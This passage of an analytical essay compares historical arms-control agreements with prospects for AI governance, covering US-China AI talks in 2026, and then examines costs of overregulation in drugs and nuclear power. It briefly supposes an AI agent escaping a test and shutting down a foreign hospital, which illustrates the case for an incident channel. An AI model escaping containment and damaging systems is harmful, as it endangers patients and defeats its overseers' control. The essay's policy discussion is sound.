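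Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and their abstentions were enough to block it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

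The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan was a serious flaw. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) quotes a complaint by Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium deposits. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal both its research and its deposits before the United States gave up anything. The Americans could then have abandoned the deal and kept the information. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers.

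Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to solve this problem. Many American officials thought that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and would need many years to build a bomb, so they saw little reason to give up their own. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building one. When foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

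Baruch also spent much of his effort trying to remove the veto, though it hardly mattered. If a country had broken the treaty, the others could have threatened war whatever the voting rules said. But he had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, so he had little room to compromise.

A better design could have had each side reveal something at every stage, which would have answered Wallace's complaint. An earlier State Department plan had allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But a fairer sequence would not have made Stalin welcome inspectors, and American generals would still have wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe.

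Zaidi and Dafoe think that more careful policymaking would probably not have been enough, and that success required a very different history. They suggest several possibilities, including equal military strength, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or leaders who worried much more about an arms race. The smallest change they suggest is Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, which the historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated might have brought in more accommodating successors. Even those successors would have had to let foreigners inspect their most secret factories while the Americans still had bombs. Historians know less about Soviet thinking than American thinking, so any claim about what Soviet leaders would have accepted is fairly uncertain.

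The alternatives to agreement included preventive attack as well as an arms race. Some American generals wanted to attack Soviet atomic plants before the Soviets could produce a bomb. Truman's government was unwilling, and it also lacked the means, since it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and didn't know where most of the targets were.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. There were four at the time. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

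The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Its non-nuclear members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear states promise to negotiate towards disarmament. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 190 countries had signed, only North Korea withdrew in the first fifty years, and no country had produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty's inspections.

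The treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed partly because it required much less of the superpowers, which kept their weapons. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The treaty also benefited non-nuclear countries by making their neighbours less likely to build a bomb.

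The difference between Kennedy's forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states and today's nine does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to emphasise the danger. His forecast could also have been wrong for reasons unrelated to any treaty.

Comparing members with non-members is subject to the selection effect described earlier, because countries that never wanted a bomb could sign without giving anything up. Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant link. These results are similar to those of Hoffman's pooled review, which found no measurable overall effect for security treaties.

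Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with selection in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its other characteristics, and compared members with similar non-members. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that it settles the question. The method works only if the data show which countries wanted a bomb, and countries hide that. Suppose countries keen on a bomb have a 20 per cent chance of pursuing one each year and the rest have a 0.5 per cent chance, whether or not they have signed the treaty. If about 32 per cent of non-members and 3 per cent of members were keen, a treaty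 with no effect would produce almost exactly these figures. That would be a very large hidden difference between countries that look alike in the data, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks suggest that only a large one could reverse their result. A smaller difference could still put the true effect well below sixfold.

There are other explanations for the small number of nuclear states:

- **Alliances.** West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear protection.
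- **Cost.** Sweden gave up its programme in the 1960s, partly because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces.
- **American pressure.** Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but secretly kept working towards a bomb until the United States made it stop in 1988.

These causes often worked through the treaty. South Korea ratified it in 1975 under American and Canadian pressure, while its government was secretly trying to build a bomb. Without the treaty, Washington could still have threatened to withdraw its protection, but it would have had no signed promise to point to and no international inspectors to send.

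The treaty can also bind later governments. A leader who wants a bomb may inherit a ratification from a predecessor who didn't, and expelling the inspectors would reveal the plan. In that case, the treaty makes a difference even though the country didn't want a bomb when it signed. The evidence as a whole suggests that the NPT slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show by how much.

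### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1972, governments agreed to ban biological weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. His advisers thought that biological weapons were of little military use and that nuclear weapons would deter an attack anyway. The United States could sign without inspections because it expected to lose little if the Soviet Union cheated.

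The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. It employed tens of thousands of people and worked on weapons using diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but couldn't prove it.

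Western governments learned how large Biopreparat was only in 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. By then the Soviet programme had been breaching the convention for well over a decade. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that Soviet officials had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If they believed this, inspections of American laboratories might have removed one of their reasons for continuing.

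Governments negotiated for years over adding inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. The same conflict between transparency and security had troubled Stalin. The American argument has some force, because a laboratory that makes vaccines needs much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons.

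### What helped agreements to last

Four features help to explain the different results.

| | Baruch Plan | NPT | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors detect the materials? | Perhaps, if Stalin had let them in | Usually | Rarely |
| Do only a few countries supply them? | American officials thought so | Yes, especially at first | No |
| Do rivals fear the same outcome? | Not enough | Yes, the spread of the bomb | To some extent |
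| Can a country bear being cheated? | No | Often, if it has a strong ally | The United States thought so |
| Result | No agreement | Agreement that mostly held | Agreement with massive cheating |

Three cases can't show which feature matters most, and patterns are easy to find once the results are known. Another case provides a rough check. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements to limit missiles from their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict AI rules, cites them as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate, though it accepts that the agreements did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals.

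SALT had three of the four features. Satellites could count missile silos without anyone entering the country, which avoided most of the conflict between transparency and security. Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. Each also had so many missiles that a few hidden ones on the other side would not have changed much. The fourth feature, a small number of suppliers, was irrelevant because both countries built their own missiles. Having few suppliers seems to help mainly with keeping newcomers out, and much less with restraining two rivals that already have the technology.

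### AI chips, models and research

Chips are the easiest part of AI to detect. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of them in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, so satellites could find many of the sites. Inspectors would have more trouble working out what the chips were doing, because a chip that trains a dangerous model looks just like one that forecasts the weather. The purpose of bomb-grade uranium is easier to judge because it has few peaceful uses.

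A limit on chips would also weaken over time. If researchers doubled the efficiency of training every year, then after three years a country would need only 12,500 chips for training that once took 100,000. The negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and both sides would have to agree each time.

AI models are much harder to inspect, because a person can carry one on a few hard drives. Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks China can't accept an agreement that gives outsiders access to its confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. An inspector who could copy the weights could leave with the whole model, which isn't possible with a missile in a silo.

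Research is even harder to control by agreement. A team that studies how AI systems deceive people could use its results to make those systems safer or more dangerous, much as a vaccine laboratory's work can protect people or harm them. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord also argues that key ideas would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists built the first atomic bomb, so rivals would stay close behind.

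Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so several proposals treat chips as the equivalent of uranium. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out. This resembles the bargain in the NPT, and critics complain that both divide the world into haves and have-nots.

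This control may not last. The US Commerce Department tightened its limits on 16 November 2026, including limits on Chinese firms that rent computing power abroad. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that China had ordered few of the best American chips it was still allowed to buy because it was building its own industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. If China catches up, a club that controls the chip supply could still restrain smaller countries but would have much less influence over China, its main concern.

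The United States and China used to have little shared fear of AI. American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Their suspicion may have come partly from the export controls that had already limited China's capabilities. By May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments enough for them to explore an emergency channel. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the dangers of AI are harder to see than those of the atomic bomb, which had destroyed two cities before anyone negotiated over it.

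The biggest obstacle may be how much a state could lose if its rival cheats. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's power. If a small lead could become a decisive one, a government would face the same problem as the state with −100 points at stake, and even very good inspections might not satisfy it.

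Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology implies instead that states could bear the losses from a rival's cheating. If societies take decades to put a new capability to use, a rival that cheats for a year gains only a modest advantage. That would make agreement easier to reach but less urgent.

Other researchers hope that threats could limit the damage from cheating. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power would deter the others from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. This would need no inspectors, but a government might attack because it misread what a rival's data centre was doing. The threatened attacks resemble the strikes that American generals considered in the 1940s, though modern governments would probably know more about where their targets were.

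It is also unclear whether China catching up would help. Equal strength makes it easier to find a bargain that treats both sides alike, which is why Zaidi and Dafoe include it among the conditions that might have saved international control. But Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which races between closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous. An agreement might therefore be both easiest to reach and most needed when the race is close.

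### The talks between the United States and China

In November 2024, in Peru, the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI".

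The channel had no starting date, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings and let the two countries share good methods for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

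At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to Chinese state media, Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards. Asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

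The military pledge is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense because it requires little that either government would not do anyway, since generals have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. Outsiders would also find it very hard to tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. If both countries keep the promise, that will be weak evidence that they could keep a more demanding one.

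The incident channel could be more useful, though it doesn't remove the incentive to race. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital. Without a quick explanation, Beijing might treat the accident as an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which incidents to share. The channel therefore depends on the domestic laws that Congress has been slow to pass.

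Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still thought talking could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

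### The United Nations and the prospects for a wider agreement

The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The panel publishes annual reports that summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but it does not tell governments what to do. A separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets all member states discuss the subject.

The panel could help rival states come to share the same fears, because governments that dismiss an American warning may listen to a group that includes their own scientists. It can't inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop. Chatham House accepts that such efforts have some value, but says that no international institution has made substantial progress on governing AI and that none yet seems well suited to handling a global AI crisis. Existing institutions lack technical skill, speed and enforcement powers,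 and the UN usually works by consensus, which tends to produce weak texts.

That judgement still seems right, because what the United States and China agreed in the autumn of 2026 was bilateral and gave no international body new powers. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may emerge only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. The history of the atomic bomb partly supports this. Hiroshima persuaded officials to consider plans they would normally have called naive, but most lost interest within about a year. A crisis may therefore help most if negotiators already have a design both sides could accept.

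More hopefully, the small steps of 2026 could be followed by larger agreements, as the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union was. The two countries set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests that summer, the NPT five years later and the SALT limits in 1972. The hotline probably didn't cause the later treaties, since the same fear could explain them all.

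Unlike a limit on models or research, an incident channel would also let a country that suffers an attack check the other's account without sending in inspectors. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese investigators could compare the hospital's own records with what Washington told them. After several incidents, they would have some evidence of whether Washington's reports were honest.

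## When government control does harm

If the United States and China agreed to give up a kind of AI research that was useful and not very dangerous, both could be worse off even if they kept the agreement. Domestic rules carry the same risk, because a government can notice a technology in time, pass a law and enforce it, and still do more harm than it prevents. Economists call this government failure, by analogy with market failure.

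Opponents of regulating a technology have several good arguments. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people discover most dangers and remedies by using things, so a government that demands proof of safety first can leave its citizens poorer and less safe. Buyers, insurers and courts already punish the makers of many bad products. Rules also tend to pile up, like the procedures Pahlka described. Finally, officials have a personal reason to be too cautious.

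### Harm that nobody sees

A drug regulator can approve a harmful drug or delay a good one. Suppose a new heart drug would save 2,000 lives a year but has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden defect that would kill 10,000 people before doctors noticed. Another year of trials would reveal the defect. On average, approving the drug now would lead to 500 deaths (0.05 × 10,000), and waiting a year would lead to 1,900 (0.95 × 2,000). Waiting would save lives overall only if the chance of a defect were above about 17 per cent.

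But an official who approves the drug has a one in twenty chance of having to explain 10,000 deaths to a legislature. If the official waits, the 1,900 families will probably never complain, because they can't know that the drug would have saved their relatives. Excessive regulation can look harmless because the benefit it blocks never appears, which is the prevention paradox in reverse.

The asymmetry has exceptions. Thalidomide's victims were easy to see because the drug caused unusual deformities. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common, so its victims were harder to identify. It stayed on the American market from 1999 to 2004, and researchers led by a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease. The victims of delay can also make themselves visible. In October 1988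 about a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created quicker routes for drugs against deadly diseases.

### The American drug law of 1962

Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the FDA found within a fixed period that the company had not shown the drug to be safe. Hardly anyone supervised experiments on patients. David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), reports that although the FDA never approved thalidomide, about 20,000 Americans took it as an "experimental" drug. Ten of the women who took it had deformed babies.

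The 1962 amendments required proof that drugs worked, removed the FDA's deadline for deciding on applications, and gave the agency control over human trials. Applications became much longer. Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what the law had cost consumers, in four steps:

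1. Count the missing drugs. Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962, in which the number of new chemical entities (drugs with a formula nobody had sold before) depended on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already invented. The equation predicted about 41 a year after 1962, but companies introduced only about 16.
2. Value them. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Peltzman put the lost surplus at $300 million to $400 million a year.
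3. Subtract the waste avoided. If companies had been fooling doctors, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors gained experience. But new entities introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3 per cent of the prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. Using expert ratings and pessimistic assumptions instead, Peltzman got a saving of $100 million to $150 million a year, and less than half that after allowing for doctors to learn.
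4. Add the effect on prices. With fewer new rivals, existing drugs cost consumers about $50 million a year more.

Peltzman concluded that the law was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

This estimate assumes that the pattern of 1948–62 would have continued without the law. That is questionable, because thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious anyway. Britain is a useful comparison because it had the same scandal. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54 per cent. Peltzman's equation implies a fall of about 61 per cent. British companies also wanted to sell in America, so the law may have reduced British introductions too. Something specific to the United States therefore probably cut the flow of new drugs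 by at least half, and the law is the obvious candidate.

Peltzman's low estimate of waste is less convincing. Seidman points out that doctors can learn little about whether a drug works without large controlled trials, because many patients get better anyway. Steady sales therefore don't show that a drug worked. After 1962 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the drugs that companies had introduced under the old law. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, nearly a third.

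Many of the worst products were combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman mostly left out because the data on them were poor. Introductions of new drugs other than new chemical entities, most of them combinations, fell from about 298 a year to 94. If many of the combinations that were no longer introduced would have been useless, Peltzman missed much of the law's benefit. The new chemical entities may also have improved. The American Medical Association's evaluations suggested that 16 of 80 from 1960–62 were of doubtful value or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70, though Peltzman noted that this difference could be due to chance.

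Defenders of the law also argue that it made people trust medicines. Peltzman accepted that a reliable certificate could increase demand, but found no sign of this by 1970. The typical new drug sold no better than before, and sales of older drugs grew no faster than expected. However, his comparison is between trust after 1962 and trust before the scandal. If confidence would have collapsed without the law, keeping it steady was a benefit that these figures don't measure.

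The 1973 paper did not cover safety. In a separate study, Peltzman compared the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major new treatments. Seidman calls that comparison highly speculative, since nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented.

### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared drugs one by one and found that many reached patients in Britain years before they reached patients in the United States, a delay called the "drug lag". The comparison is with a United States that approved drugs as quickly as Britain did, so whether the lag did harm depends on which drugs Britain had first.

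One of them was practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain from 1970. Wardell estimated that it could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But doctors found that it had damaged the eyes of hundreds of British patients and scarred the lining of some patients' abdomens, sometimes fatally. Its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975, and it never went on sale in the United States. The FDA's caution spared Americans these injuries, but it may have led to many more deaths, because other drugs of the same type that do prevent deaths after a heart attack also arrived late.

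*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which argues that the FDA does more harm than good, also points to "off-label" prescribing, in which American doctors prescribe an approved drug for a use that the FDA has never reviewed. Critics treat this as an example of a market that doesn't require proof of effectiveness. But it is a poor guide to what would happen if the rules were abolished, because every drug in that market has already passed the FDA's safety review and worked for at least one disease.

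Faster approval probably does the most good in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" compared with slower approval, because the vaccines helped the whole economy as well as people's health. This finding supports fast approval when a disease is spreading and large trials have already produced clear results, but it is much weaker evidence for approving a drug without such trials.

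### Nuclear power and the coal burned instead

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply over half of American electricity by 2000, but it supplied about 20 per cent. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes the shortfall to a "regulatory ratchet", in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomic. The essay does not test this explanation. Korzekwa's claim that safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive has a similar weakness, because it implies that costs would otherwise have stayed near their level around 1970.

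Growth in electricity demand also slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities were cancelling reactors well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Interest rates rose above 10 per cent, which is very damaging to a plant that takes ten years to build and earns nothing until it is finished. Over ten years, a $1 billion debt grows to about $1.6 billion at 5 per cent interest and $3.1 billion at 12 per cent.

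In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the construction costs of American nuclear plants. They found that "soft" costs such as supervising workers caused over half of the rise between 1976 and 1987, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. But the costs of regulation and management are hard to separate. If a new rule makes a builder redo pipework, the extra supervision will look like a management cost.

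The two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024, cost about $35 billion, more than double the original estimate. Much of the overrun came after regulators licensed the project in 2012. The builders had an unfinished design and faulty prefabricated parts, and the main contractor went bankrupt. South Korea built similar reactors repeatedly and reported falling costs. Regulation was probably an important cause of the increase in American costs, but removing it would not have returned them to their 1970 level.

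Germany is a clearer case because its government closed working reactors. It had extended their lives in 2010, but reversed that decision within days of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. It soon shut eight of its seventeen reactors for good. The government noticed a danger, made a decision and enforced it very quickly, but the decision may have been wrong.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) uses hourly power plant data and machine learning to estimate how much other plants would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. It finds that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output. It puts the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* puts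 the extra deaths at 1,100 a year. That works out at over $7 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value placed on a life.

The version that Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022 has a lower range, €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Even so, the accident risk would have to be very high to justify the closures. At €500 billion per serious accident, closing about ten reactors would break even only if they would otherwise have had one every 60 to 170 years. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents of their scale in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, a rate of about one every 1,000 years for ten reactors.

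The baseline is a Germany that kept its reactors and changed little else. That is reasonable for the first few years but less certain later, because the closures were part of a wider energy policy, and Germany might have built less wind and solar if it had kept more nuclear power. A worldwide estimate needs a bolder assumption. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would have generated the same electricity as nuclear power, and calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths.

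### The narrow corridor

The examples so far involve governments that meant well. A government that is good at controlling technology might also use that ability to control its citizens.

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that liberty survives only while the powers of the state and society roughly balance. Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, they called a state that is so strong it suppresses its people a "Despotic Leviathan" and one too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights an "Absent Leviathan." The corridor between these two is narrow because the state and society both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly strengthen one of them.

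In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

AI could make a state overbearing, first by making it easier to monitor people. Today, police usually look at camera footage after someone reports a crime, but AI could watch every camera all the time. Governments could then enforce every rule against everyone. Many laws would be oppressive if enforced this way, because legislators expected officials to use discretion. The paper's example is Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. In 2022 the American safety regulator had the company recall it, although police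 officers often ignore people who do the same. AI could also replace the officials who carry out orders, which would leave decisions to very few people and mean that a tyrant relied on fewer officials who might refuse to obey.

A state could become powerless if companies and individuals adopt AI faster than the government does. They could use AI to create false identities and complicated financial arrangements that officials can't follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any agency could check. Organisations run largely by AI might also provide better services than the state, giving people less reason to obey or fund it.

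These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured where the corridor's edges are. Better information doesn't automatically give a state more power. Bullock and colleagues themselves describe a tax department whose AI correctly identified fake companies, but which was slow to act because it had no procedure for following up. Both dangers could also occur in the same country. A government might track every protester but be unable to control the company whose AI it uses to do so, which would fit Mann's remark that democracies are feeble against dominant groups.

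### Steering without oppressing

Many of the most capable states are also among the freest, so capacity doesn't lead to oppression by itself. But a later ruler can inherit that capacity and use it to do harm. Before 1940, the Netherlands kept, for ordinary administrative purposes, an unusually complete population register that recorded religion. The German occupiers used it to find Jews. About three-quarters of the country's Jews were killed, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians give other reasons for the difference too, but in 1943 the Dutch resistance thought the records important enough to attack Amsterdam's registry office.

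The danger of government control depends largely on whom the government has to watch. Aircraft inspectors visit factories and airlines, and their powers would be of little use to a government that wanted to silence a newspaper. If anyone could build a catastrophic weapon at home, as in Bostrom's "vulnerable world" scenario, inspectors would have to watch everyone.

People disagree about which of these AI resembles. Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett argue that enforcing a very long pause in AI development would probably require a worldwide government or police state. They worry that research would move to permissive countries, and that better algorithms would eventually let people build advanced AI on a personal computer. AI Impacts replies that governments have held back several technologies for about fifty years without such measures. It argues that innovation depends on clusters of skilled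 people and money that rarely move intact to another country, and that the hardware for leading AI models is expensive and easy to track. AI Impacts presents this mainly as an intuition with historical support, and AI is harder to control than its historical cases in one respect, because AI models can be copied onto a hard drive, unlike physical technologies such as nuclear reactors.

For now, a government could learn a lot about the most powerful AI by inspecting a few companies, without reading private messages. Such inspections would reveal less as the computing this AI requires gets cheaper. Powers over a few companies can also do political harm. A government that decides which models may operate could favour models that flatter it or punish companies it dislikes, as some people suspected after the order against Anthropic in June 2026.

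Bullock and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- **Privacy technology.** Some systems can answer one question about a set of data without revealing the rest. An official could learn whether a driver has a licence without seeing the driver's address or journeys.
- **Human decisions.** As in Caputo's proposal, officials would make the final decisions. This works only if they have time to think. Someone who approves 480 recommendations in an eight-hour day has one minute for each.
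- **Openness.** The social network X publishes the algorithm that decides which users' corrections appear under posts, and it favours corrections supported by people who usually disagree.
- **Limited access to secrets.** Officials could get through someone's privacy protections only in defined circumstances. The Clipper chip was an earlier, failed attempt at this.
- **Understanding the AI.** Researchers are trying to explain a model's decisions from its inner workings or its written reasoning, but neither method is reliable yet.

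Most of these safeguards depend on a government that wants to keep them. A legislature can repeal a privacy law, and a ruler can dismiss the official who reviews decisions. Not collecting the information offers stronger protection. If the Dutch register had left out religion, the occupiers would have had to gather that information themselves, which would have given people more time to hide. AI could shorten that time by inferring a person's religion or politics from other records, so governments would also need to limit how officials can combine those records.

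### Too little control and too much

For ordinary products, neither error is always larger. The table compares four cases.

| Case | Error | Who bore the harm | What a change of policy could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Too little control | The public, especially young children | It cut new exposure, but didn't repair earlier damage |
| Thalidomide in Europe | Too little control | Thousands of babies | It stopped new cases, but the injuries were permanent |
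| Delayed heart drugs | Too much control | Patients who never knew about the drugs | It helped only later patients |
| German reactor closures | Too much control | People who breathed pollution from coal | Very little, since closed reactors are hard to restart |

A government can lift a restriction, but it can't undo the deaths the restriction caused in the meantime. This weakens the common argument that caution is the safer mistake because it can be reversed. When restrictions stop a country from building reactors, its engineers retire and its suppliers close, so repealing them doesn't bring the industry back. A bad restriction may also last longer than a bad product, since people injured by a product have a reason to campaign against it, while people harmed by delay often don't know that they were.

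The comparison between too little and too much government control changes when a single mistake could kill millions of people. Too little control can then cause a loss that no later government can correct, although too much can, at the extreme, produce a government so strong that nobody can remove it. The harms also fall on different people. A company that releases a dangerous AI model makes a profit while people in other countries share the risk, but an oppressive system for controlling AI would mainly harm the citizens who live under it.

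Suppose a restriction on AI would cost €6 billion in lost benefits and might prevent a €1 trillion catastrophe. It would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.6 percentage points. If enforcing it required monitoring everyone's computers, with a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dictatorship as bad as the catastrophe, it would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.6 points. If enforcement required only inspecting a dozen data centres, with a dictatorship risk of one in 10,000, the reduction would have to be more than 0.61 points.
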